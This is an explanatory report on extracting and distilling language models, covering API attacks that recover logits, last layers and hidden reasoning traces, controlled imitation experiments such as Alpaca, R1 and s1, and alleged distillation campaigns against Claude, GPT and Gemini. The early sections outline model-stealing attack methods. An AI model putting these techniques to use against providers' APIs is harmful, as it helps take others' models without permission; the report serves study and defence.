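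Ellis and colleagues studied how much an outsider could still learn if the API returned one log-probability for each token. They combined these values with response times, which are hard to hide and tend to rise with the number of layers when a prompt is long. They tested this on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters. Their estimates of width were off by 23% on average, and four of the 32 were exactly right. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, their estimates of depth and total size were off by about 50%.

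These rough estimates took between 100 billion and a trillion tokens per model, which made the method 12 to 190 times as costly as the 2024 attack. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, the median of about 400 billion tokens would cost $400,000. In 2024, $200 had been enough to find the exact width of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The restrictions therefore seem to have worked fairly well against this kind of theft, though they didn't eliminate it.

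The method might also do worse on a real service. Ellis and colleagues calibrated their timing estimates on models they ran themselves, and an outsider would not know a commercial provider's hardware or traffic. If the newest models really return no log-probabilities, the part of the method that finds the width would not work on them. It might work on older models, since some APIs still return log-probabilities for those.

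Hiding log-probabilities may not be enough if customers can still set a logit bias. Normally, neither log-probabilities nor the model's choice of token can reveal a constant added to every logit. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that tiny rounding errors can reveal it when a server adds a customer's bias to the logits, even if the customer sees only which token the model picks. They recovered exact logits from Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on all 128 test inputs, using three popular programs for running language models.

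The researchers also recovered the entire last layer of a public model with only 260,000 parameters, up to the usual unknown mixing. That layer has a width of 64 and a vocabulary of 512, so it holds fewer than 33,000 weights. They did all of this on their own servers, under stable conditions that a busy commercial service may not provide. A fairly simple remedy for the leak is to subtract the largest logit from all the others before adding the bias.

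Commercial APIs have also leaked hidden reasoning traces, which competitors could use as training data. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered such traces from the APIs of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and they disclosed the problem to the providers.

### What permission makes it possible to know

The 2024 test is strong evidence because OpenAI cooperated, so Carlini and colleagues could ask the company whether their measurement was correct. Finlayson and colleagues had to guess why theirs was not a round number. The 2024 test also ran on the real service, with its normal prices and rounding, so the costs for ada and babbage are amounts somebody actually paid. They are best understood as upper limits on the price of the queries, since a later attacker might find a cheaper method. They exclude the researchers' salaries, which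 were probably much higher.

Permission also limited what the researchers could test. They recovered weights from only two models, both old, and all five models they tested belonged to one company. Carlini and colleagues say the attack also applied to GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2, but they base this claim on the features of those APIs, not on a published extraction.

The test cannot show whether anyone else had used the same weakness. Two teams found it independently, and a third could have found it and said nothing. The providers might be able to find signs of this in old logs, but there is no publicly known case of a criminal or competitor stealing a last layer. A competitor that wanted a product to sell probably had little reason to steal one, since it could have spent the same $8,000 on answers from gpt-3.5-turbo and trained its own model on them, a method called distillation. Carlini and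 colleagues left open whether their attack was a greater threat than distillation.

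## Controlled experiments in imitating a stronger model

A competitor that pays for a model's answers instead of its weights needs to know how much of the model's ability it can copy by training on them. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by training weaker models, called students, on a stronger model's outputs and measuring what changed. In the early experiments, students learned the stronger model's style and little else. Later students improved greatly at mathematics and programming.

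### What the student trains on

The copier uses the teacher's answers to fine-tune a student, which means continuing the training of an existing model on a new and much smaller set of examples. The student reads a prompt and the beginning of the teacher's answer, then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's actual next token more probable. For a prompt x and an answer with tokens y₁ to yₙ, the aim is to reduce

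−Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability. A token to which the student gave a probability of 90% adds only 0.11 to this total, while one to which it gave 1% adds 4.6. Most of the adjustment therefore happens where the teacher wrote something that the student would not have written.

This formula uses only the teacher's text, not its weights, size or design, so the student can have a completely different architecture. In the original form of distillation, the student also matched the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the tokens it could have written but didn't. APIs don't return enough information for that, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and what people now call distillation is mostly training on another model's text.

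A student can lower its total loss on the teacher's answers by learning the facts in them, the methods that produced them, or just the teacher's habits of phrasing. Because those habits appear in every answer, while any one fact appears in very few, a student can lower its loss a lot while learning little that a customer would pay for.

### Alpaca and the problem of style

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheap imitation could be. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produce 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion weights, on these examples. The fine-tuning took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

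To evaluate the result, the five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. The prompts covered tasks such as writing emails and social media posts, and the students acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity. They also found that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which was replaced as the capital in 1974.

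Other groups soon built similar models, and one group claimed that its model had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Many people in the technology industry concluded that closed models would soon have no advantage. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested that idea more rigorously. Two of them, Wallace and Song, had copied the commercial translation systems three years earlier.

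The researchers trained models with between 1.5 billion and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of conversation. They didn't need to query OpenAI's API for any of it, because people had already posted large numbers of ChatGPT's answers online. About 70 paid raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged around 70% of the best imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better, and GPT-4 gave similar results when the researchers used it as a judge.

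But on every test with definite answers, covering exam questions, factual questions and programming, the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes did worse. Training the students on more conversations didn't help.

The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA model also used a list 13% of the time, the best-trained student 81%, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for LLaMA to 98% for the student. One student, asked to compare two machine-learning methods, produced an overview, a tidy list of differences and a summary, but the content was completely wrong, which a rater without the relevant expertise could easily miss.

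Narrow imitation worked much better. For one experiment, the researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short factual questions with answers, in the style of a test called Natural Questions. The figures below are percentages of that test's questions answered correctly:

| Student | Before imitation | After broad conversations | After narrow question-answer pairs | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 | 31 |
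| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 | 31 |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. Some of this gain may have come from practice at giving the short answers the test requires, since 6,000 training pairs can't contain many of the facts it covers. Practice in a different style could also explain why students trained on chatty conversations got worse.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from its original training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to express what it already knows. Their imitation data was perhaps a thousandth the size of the data used to train the base models, so it could do little to fill large gaps in knowledge. A company whose base model was much better than its rivals' would therefore be fairly safe from imitation. But they thought a group with an equally good base model could easily mimic another's behaviour.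 They also noted that they had tried only simple ways of collecting data and training on it.

The student models also produced less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, so imitation can preserve some of a model's safeguards.

### Students of reasoning models

The evidence changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. DeepSeek had trained it largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The company then generated 800,000 samples with R1 and used them to fine-tune six smaller open models. Teacher and samples were both its own, so this was ordinary distillation, whatever the truth of OpenAI's allegations about the data behind R1 itself. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports these scores:

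| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
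| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 9.3% | 74.6% | 49.9% | 32.9% |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o at mathematics, although it was far behind on science and programming. DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-weight model with reinforcement learning and no teacher. After more than 10,000 training steps, it scored 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the student of the same size that had learned only from R1's text and was cheaper to train.

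In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) got a surprisingly large improvement from only 1,000 examples. Their teacher was a closed Google model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which they used only through its API, so their experiment is closer to what a commercial copier would do. The API returned reasoning traces at the time. Google later hid them, and according to Interconnects, it probably did so because it feared distillation.

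The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and fine-tuning it took 26 minutes on 16 processors.

| Version of the student | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before imitation | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| The same, made to reason for longer | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The teacher scored 60.0% on AIME. In the last row, the software adds the word "Wait" when the student is about to stop reasoning and makes it continue, a technique that does not depend on Gemini. The "before" scores are also a rough baseline for DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, which came from the same family of models and scored 46 points above that baseline on AIME.

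AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so small differences in score mean little. The s1 student went from 8 correct answers to 15, and it also improved on the other two tests, which are larger.

The figure of 1,000 examples understates what a copier would have to collect. Muennighoff and colleagues obtained traces for 59,000 questions, then picked 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented, judging partly by the length of the traces. A student trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool scored only 36.7% on AIME. One trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3%, solving one more problem than the student trained on the selected 1,000, but its training took 394 processor-hours instead of 7. Careful selection greatly reduced training time, but it required collecting the larger set first.

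### New abilities and old ones

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student learned to reason during its original training, which covered trillions of tokens and included many worked solutions, and that the 1,000 examples merely activated this ability. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise describes reasoning as latent in the original weights. A company may not care where an ability came from if it can now sell it. But if imitation can only bring out abilities a student already has, the student's own training limits how much anyone can copy.

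One way to investigate is to give a model many attempts at each problem. If it has a probability p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. Training that raises the per-attempt chance to 50% makes the model much more useful, but the model could already solve the problem sometimes. If a student solves problems that the original model fails hundreds of times in a row, the student has probably learned something new.

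By this test, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student did gain new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares it with its base model and with a version of that base trained by reinforcement learning. Only the distilled student could solve problems beyond the base model's range. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) suggests that this gain may have come from new mathematical knowledge, which the student could have picked up along with R1's way of reasoning from up to 800,000 of R1's answers. When the researchers trained a student on reasoning patterns without new knowledge, it became more accurate but could not solve a wider range of problems. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) also found that distillation widened the range of problems students could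 solve given many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve accuracy on the first attempt.

In all these experiments, nobody knows exactly what the base model had already learned. Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They filled 25 tables with random digits, so a model could give the right entry only if it had memorised it. Their student models had memorised 20 of the tables and could look up a chain of entries, using each result in the next step. The students had not memorised the other five tables and couldn't do branching calculations, in which a model must set one result aside while it works out another. The researchers then gave some students a teacher that had memorised the other five tables, and others a teacher that could do branching calculations.

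The skill transferred well, but the facts barely did. Across four models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion weights, students of the branching teacher solved an average of 79% of problems whose structure they had never seen, while students whose teacher had nothing new to teach solved under 1%. Students of the other teacher correctly answered 13% of simple questions about the new tables and solved under 1% of the problems that chained several of those lookups.

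Tang and Yang saw the same pattern outside their invented world. A student model that learned from a mathematics teacher improved its score on competition problems from 17.4% to 23.9%. Another student learned from a teacher that could answer 84.6% of a set of questions about events in 2026, but the student's score on them fell from 11.3% to 9.6%.

This doesn't mean that facts can't be copied through an API. In the method Tang and Yang were testing, the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token of it, which few API customers can obtain. The standard version reduces

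Σ p_student × log(p_student / p_teacher)

where the sum runs over the tokens that could come next. If the student would almost never write the correct digit, that digit has almost no weight in the sum, and the student gets little push towards it. When the researchers swapped the two probabilities, so that the teacher's choices carried the weight, accuracy on simple questions about the new tables rose from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another. Results were nearly identical when the student trained on text that the teacher had written, and that is much closer to what a copier does with an API.

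Facts can therefore transfer, but only if the copier asks about them. A student model that has practised branching on some problems can do it on others, but learning one table doesn't teach it the contents of another. Copying all of a large model's knowledge would require answers that cover all of it, and Gudibande and colleagues had already judged that broad copying would need data approaching the scale of the original training data.

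The experiment also counts against the idea that fine-tuning only activates abilities a model already has. These students had already learned every fact they needed for the branching problems, yet they failed almost all of them until they learned from a teacher. But the tasks were artificial and the models small, so fine-tuning may still have mostly activated abilities that the s1 student had gained from its much broader original training.

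### Why reasoning students did better

Better base models are part of the answer. Gudibande and colleagues found that starting from a larger model improved results far more than adding imitation data, and DeepSeek's larger student models generally did better. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was a much stronger starting point than the LLaMA models of 2023, but it still solved only 8 of the 30 AIME problems before it was trained on Gemini's outputs. None of these studies ran the clearest test, which would be to train the old LLaMA models on modern reasoning traces.

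The traces probably matter at least as much, because they show the student how to reach an answer. In one problem that the s1 student solved, two players take turns removing one or four counters from a stack, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The problem asks for how many starting stack sizes, up to 2,024 counters, the second player can force a win, and the answer is 809. A student trained on only the question and that number would learn to answer 809 to this question, which would not help it solve any other.

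The s1 student's working is much more informative. It starts with stacks of one, two and three counters and builds up a list of the sizes that are bad for whoever moves next: 2, 5, 7, 10, 12 and so on. It notices that these are the multiples of five and the numbers two above them, then counts 404 of one and 405 of the other. A student that trains on text like this practises trying small cases, looking for a pattern and counting carefully, all of which help with other problems. Formally, if r is the trace and a the answer, the quantity that training reduces splits into two parts:

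−log p(r, a | x) = −Σₜ log p(rₜ | x, r₁ … rₜ₋₁) − log p(a | x, r)

The sum covers the steps of the working, and each step is a fairly small move from the one before. The last term covers the answer given the working, and by then the answer is easy. A student trained without the working has to learn to go straight from the question to 809.

A student model trained on reasoning traces also writes out its reasoning on new problems, so it does more computation on hard questions. On one set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 and solved 24.7%.

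The s1 data is good evidence that the reasoning in the training solutions matters more than whether their final answers are correct. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions to be correct, but the student model still improved after training on them. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that training on a small number of distilled examples could beat reinforcement learning on the same base model. The distilled model tried several approaches and commented on its own progress more often than the model trained with reinforcement learning.

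*Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) used the same method to train the same small student with several different teachers. The student scored 75.1 on a test of writing summaries when its teacher was an 8-billion-weight reasoning model, and 56.9 when its teacher was an ordinary model of the same size, about the same as with no teacher. But the reasoning model was also much better at the task, so its better answers alone, without its traces, could explain the difference.

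Another advantage of mathematics and programming is that a computer can check the results. A copier can discard wrong answers before training, and researchers can measure progress without relying on raters who might be impressed by style. Checkable tasks probably make imitation more efficient, but they don't seem to explain the change since 2023. Gudibande and colleagues also used tests with checkable answers, including programming problems, and their broadly trained students still failed to improve. The s1 student improved even though nearly half the solutions it learned from were wrong.

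### Does the 2023 conclusion still hold?

The findings conflict less than they first appear to. Gudibande and colleagues got poor results from training on broad conversations but good results from narrow training, and s1's training was also fairly narrow. It used 1,000 hard problems, most of them quantitative, and the model was then tested on mathematics and science. The important difference is that training on reasoning generalizes more broadly than training on trivia, as Tang and Yang's student models showed. Reasoning training still helps less on tasks that depend on knowledge. The s1 student gained 23 points on AIME but only 8 on GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics.

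Gudibande and colleagues found that imitation improved style far more than ability, so they called it a moderate concern for companies. Their finding fairly describes LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT conversations, but it no longer holds in general. Imitation has since raised a score on competition mathematics from 27% to 50%, which a change of style can't do because every answer is a number that is either right or wrong. Companies with weak base models may still gain little from imitation, but the ones frontier developers worry about have strong base models, and Gudibande and colleagues expected copying to be easy in that case.

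Nobody in these experiments copied a whole frontier model. Even DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student, trained on 800,000 samples from a teacher that DeepSeek fully controlled, trailed that teacher on all four tests in the table. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a student that matches its teacher on a test may still have lost something the test doesn't measure. A copied programming assistant might solve the same exercises as the original but be worse at reporting when it is stuck.

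### From small students to a full training run

A company building a commercial model works with far more data than most of these researchers did. Gudibande and colleagues used at most 150 million tokens of imitation data, while the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model, had 20 billion, more than 130 times as many. Small experiments can't show whether gains continue at that scale or level off, as they nearly did between 1,000 and 59,000 examples in s1.

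The experiments also start with student models that have a lot to learn. A company with a mature model already has its own reasoning data, so another model's answers might add little or even make its model worse. Interconnects reports that researchers have often seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that some students scored lower on certain tasks after distillation than before, although much stronger teachers generally helped more. After imitation, a frontier developer would also run large-scale reinforcement learning, which still takes a lot of computing power because the model has to generate its own attempts.

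A competitor may also now want to copy skills other than mathematics. Interconnects argues that models are already better at mathematics than most people need, and that a leading model is more valuable as a teacher of agentic work, such as using tools to complete a long programming job. A trace of that work contains commands and their results as well as reasoning. None of the experiments described here tested whether a student model could learn agentic work from a closed model's outputs.

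## Reported copying campaigns since late 2024

Companies that sell closed models say competitors have copied them on a far larger scale than in any of these experiments. Since early 2025, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three US government agencies have reported campaigns to collect the outputs of American models, and all the companies they have named are Chinese. The accusers have published totals and conclusions but very few of the records behind them, so outsiders can compare the accusations with each other and with known dates but can't check the totals.

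### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models shortly after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. According to Interconnects, OpenAI said that DeepSeek had manipulated OpenAI's API to expose hidden reasoning traces. OpenAI said it had some evidence of distillation but published none of it, so outsiders could not tell how many queries DeepSeek had supposedly sent or how OpenAI had identified the sender.

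DeepSeek responded later that year, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the base model had trained on web pages, which include text written by other AI systems. Copying is hard to detect by comparing models because people have posted so many of ChatGPT's answers online that a new model could pick up its phrasing, or even claim to be ChatGPT, without its developer ever querying OpenAI's API. The accusation therefore depends on OpenAI's account records.

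In February 2026, OpenAI raised the matter again in a memo to the House select committee on China. The company said DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and written software to collect outputs for distillation. This accusation was more specific, but the account records remained private.

Google reported its own case that month. *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks* (Uren, 2026) puts it at 100,000 queries to Gemini. The sender, whom Google did not publicly identify, tried to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. A campaign of this size would not require a large company, since the s1 researchers had collected more than half as many Gemini traces.

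### Anthropic's February and June accusations

Anthropic was the first provider to give separate figures for named companies. In late February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and 13 million to MiniMax. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the three companies had used resellers and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

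Most of this traffic consisted of requests for help with programming, tool use and other agentic work. DeepSeek's smaller share also included requests for Claude to grade answers, and a developer can use such grades as a reward signal in reinforcement learning. Other requests were for inoffensive versions of politically sensitive questions, such as questions about dissidents. Anthropic thought DeepSeek probably wanted the reworded questions to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics.

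The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily reach, so a single account might not have looked suspicious. Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, such as variations of one prompt that arrived tens of thousands of times and all targeted the same narrow ability.

It also says it identified the companies with high confidence. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers through information attached to their requests, and it matched similar information to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on technical clues and compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services.

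Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, nearly half of the suspicious traffic moved to it within 24 hours. This is good evidence that the accounts were acting together, since thousands of unrelated customers would be unlikely to switch so quickly. It doesn't show who controlled the accounts, and Anthropic kept private the technical clues it used to identify MiniMax. It also published no account lists or researchers' names, and the one prompt it printed only approximated the real ones. Releasing more might have exposed private information and helped the copiers avoid detection, but without more evidence, readers have to trust Anthropic's identification.

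The next accusation concerned Alibaba, a much larger company. According to ChinaTechNews' *Alibaba Faces Allegations of Stealing AI Capabilities from Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic told the two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee in a 10 June letter that operators linked to Alibaba and its AI lab had used almost 25,000 fake accounts to carry out about 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. Anthropic called this the largest known distillation attack against it.

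### Two reports in September

In a joint advisory on 8 September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI (2026), accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models by extracting "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" since at least late 2024. The agencies said this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness" and that the targets included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

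The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company copied and which abilities the company wanted. It lists 12 American models for DeepSeek alone, along with uses such as legal work, creative writing and agentic functions. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, it does not give the number of exchanges or explain how the agencies identified the companies. It also does not explain why the agencies think the Chinese government probably knew.

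Two days later came Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covered everything from cyberattacks to fraud. In the chapter on distillation, Anthropic (2026) said that it had disrupted further campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. They were Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (the Chinese name of Z.AI), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. The table brings together the main figures that Anthropic has given:

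| Company | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | not given | over 150,000 | February 2026 |
| Moonshot | not given | over 3.4 million | February 2026 |
| MiniMax | not given | over 13 million | February 2026 |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | about 28.8 million | June 2026 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April 2026 | over 400,000 | September 2026 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million | September 2026 |
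| Moonshot | May to July 2026 | over 23 million | September 2026 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July 2026 | over 3.4 million | September 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | over 12.1 million | September 2026 |

The two Alibaba figures cover periods that overlap by about five weeks, so they can't simply be added together. The figures for different companies also cover periods of different lengths, which makes them hard to compare.

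Anthropic said that Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is about one exchange per account every 100 seconds, day and night, which suggests automated use. According to Anthropic, Alibaba collected Claude's reasoning traces and used them to train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models.

Anthropic also said in the report that Moonshot had secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Anthropic accused DeepSeek of doing the same with selected customers, and said that both companies had set up systems to extract Claude's reasoning for training. Xiaomi allegedly took saved conversations with its own users and ran them through Claude again to create training data. Some of the customers' requests contained sensitive business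 and government information, which Anthropic could then see.

### How China and the accused companies replied

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations in general terms. In April 2026, after a White House memo on distillation, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "pure slander", according to Uren. When the advisory appeared in September, a foreign ministry spokesperson said China's progress in AI came from its own technological strength.

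According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. It also defended distillation as a common practice, which it said American companies had used on many Chinese models. This defense doesn't deny copying, and would be needed only if some copying had taken place.

It also leaves out permission. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and allow others to distil them, whereas Anthropic forbids competitors to distil Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 report from an American think tank, accepts that distillation is a standard technique and treats authorisation as the main distinction. The US complaint is about companies that hid their identities to get outputs they weren't allowed to use for training.

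The accused companies have said little. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not responded to their request for comment when the article appeared in June. They quote Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at SenseTime and called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic also accused SenseTime less than three months later.

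Stan (2026) pointed out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry had not addressed any of the claims about particular companies. As of 10 September, no company was publicly known to have addressed them either. The companies' silence is weak evidence against them. A company might stay quiet because the accusation is true, but it might also want to avoid discussing its training data or getting involved in a dispute between two governments.

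The Chinese authorities may have taken Anthropic's allegations more seriously than these statements imply. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reports, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. The investigation doesn't establish that they did, and it concerns data leaving China rather than the copying of an American model. But the regulator can demand the companies' internal records, so it could check part of Anthropic's account in a way outsiders can't.

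### How strong the evidence is

The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) that the advisory "provided no evidence". That is fair if evidence means logs, prompts or account records that a reader could examine. SCSP has reason to support the American side, since its report is about protecting the US lead, but it still describes the providers' figures as allegations rather than independently verified counts.

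Anthropic's claims about the number and content of requests to Claude need less trust than its claims about who sent them, because every request passes through systems that Anthropic or its cloud partners run. Identifying the sender is harder, especially when requests come through a reseller. Anthropic found that some accounts in a pool used by Alibaba had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A mistake in separating this traffic would count one company's exchanges in another's total, even if every request was real.

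Anthropic has the least direct evidence of what happened to Claude's answers afterwards, because any training took place on the copiers' computers. It may have learned something about this from the requests. For example, it says that Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its training systems, which could have involved showing Claude internal code. But Anthropic hasn't published enough for readers to tell how it knows that particular transcripts went into particular Qwen models.

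Anthropic also has a lot to gain if people believe its claims. In its February post, it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for restricting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported. By June, it was asking the government for help while preparing to go public. Reports of successful copying could win it sympathy in Washington, but they could also worry investors. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, asked how well a leading AI company could defend its advantage.

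The US government has interests too, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that it wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, aligned with American interests. Critics have also accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, notes that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading pirated books for training. The settlement may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it isn't evidence about whether the accounts existed or who controlled them.

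The advisory may not be fully independent confirmation of Anthropic's account. Anthropic says it shares its findings with the authorities, so the agencies may have relied partly on the same data. They probably had other sources as well, because they accused StepFun, which isn't among the seven companies Anthropic accused, and described the copying of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Anthropic also accused Xiaomi and SenseTime, which aren't among the six companies the agencies listed.

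People at several of these companies very likely collected large quantities of Claude's outputs without permission. Anthropic described how it traced accounts to particular employees, several providers reported similar behaviour, and the accused companies have not publicly offered another explanation for the traffic. The exact totals and the claims about which finished models benefited are less certain.

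### Dates and models in the advisory

Readers can test one part of the advisory against public information. The agencies say that DeepSeek copied 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but several of these models came out after that period:

| Model on the agencies' list for DeepSeek | Public release |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
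| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The remaining two entries are "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". OpenAI hasn't released models with exactly those names, so the agencies may have meant versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

DeepSeek could not have collected outputs from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in mid-2025 unless it had access months before the public did, and the agencies don't suggest that. More likely, the agencies gave the wrong end date. DeepSeek kept releasing updated versions of V3 until late 2025, and the later ones could have used outputs from models released that summer and autumn. In that case, the copying could still have happened as described, but over a longer period.

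The dates matter more for the models that made DeepSeek famous, the original V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released the following month. Of the nine rows in the table, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were public by then, and neither was a reasoning model. The list does not include o1, whose hidden traces were the obvious target when OpenAI accused DeepSeek of taking its reasoning. The list therefore gives little support to that accusation, the best known against DeepSeek, though the agencies may have left o1 out or may know of copying that they chose not to describe.

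The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025. Anyone can download this model and run it without an account, so training on its outputs hardly counts as extracting the "restricted proprietary functionalities" that the agencies describe. The list also includes GPT-3, which was about five years old when the alleged campaign began and whose outputs would have been poor training data. The agencies may have listed every model they found Moonshot using, without separating out those it needed false accounts to reach.

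Another claim about Moonshot is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own report. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Two days later, Anthropic said that only one of its distillation cases had involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. That may have been the Zhipu case, since Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills and gave up because of the model's safeguards. Anthropic's account of Moonshot mentions Opus models but not Fable. Moonshot might have obtained Fable's outputs from a reseller, which Anthropic says some companies do, or the agencies might have evidence that Anthropic lacks.

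These problems suggest that nobody carefully checked the lists before publication, so the individual entries are less reliable than the general accusation of large-scale copying. They don't show that the agencies invented the campaigns.

### How much the copying helped

The agencies' strongest claim, that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' AI development, is based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale shows how much the companies collected, but the agencies would need other evidence to show how much this improved the companies' models.

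Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on the open model Olmo 3, was much more cautious in interpreting Anthropic's February figures. Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, but the company's 150,000 exchanges were only about 1% of the total. Lambert suspected that they came from a small team and expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next major model.

Moonshot and MiniMax had collected far more. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated their combined total at 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 7 to 20 times the size of the Olmo 3 fine-tuning set, so it could be enough to improve a model meaningfully. But Lambert did not consider distillation crucial to what Chinese companies achieve after the initial training of their models.

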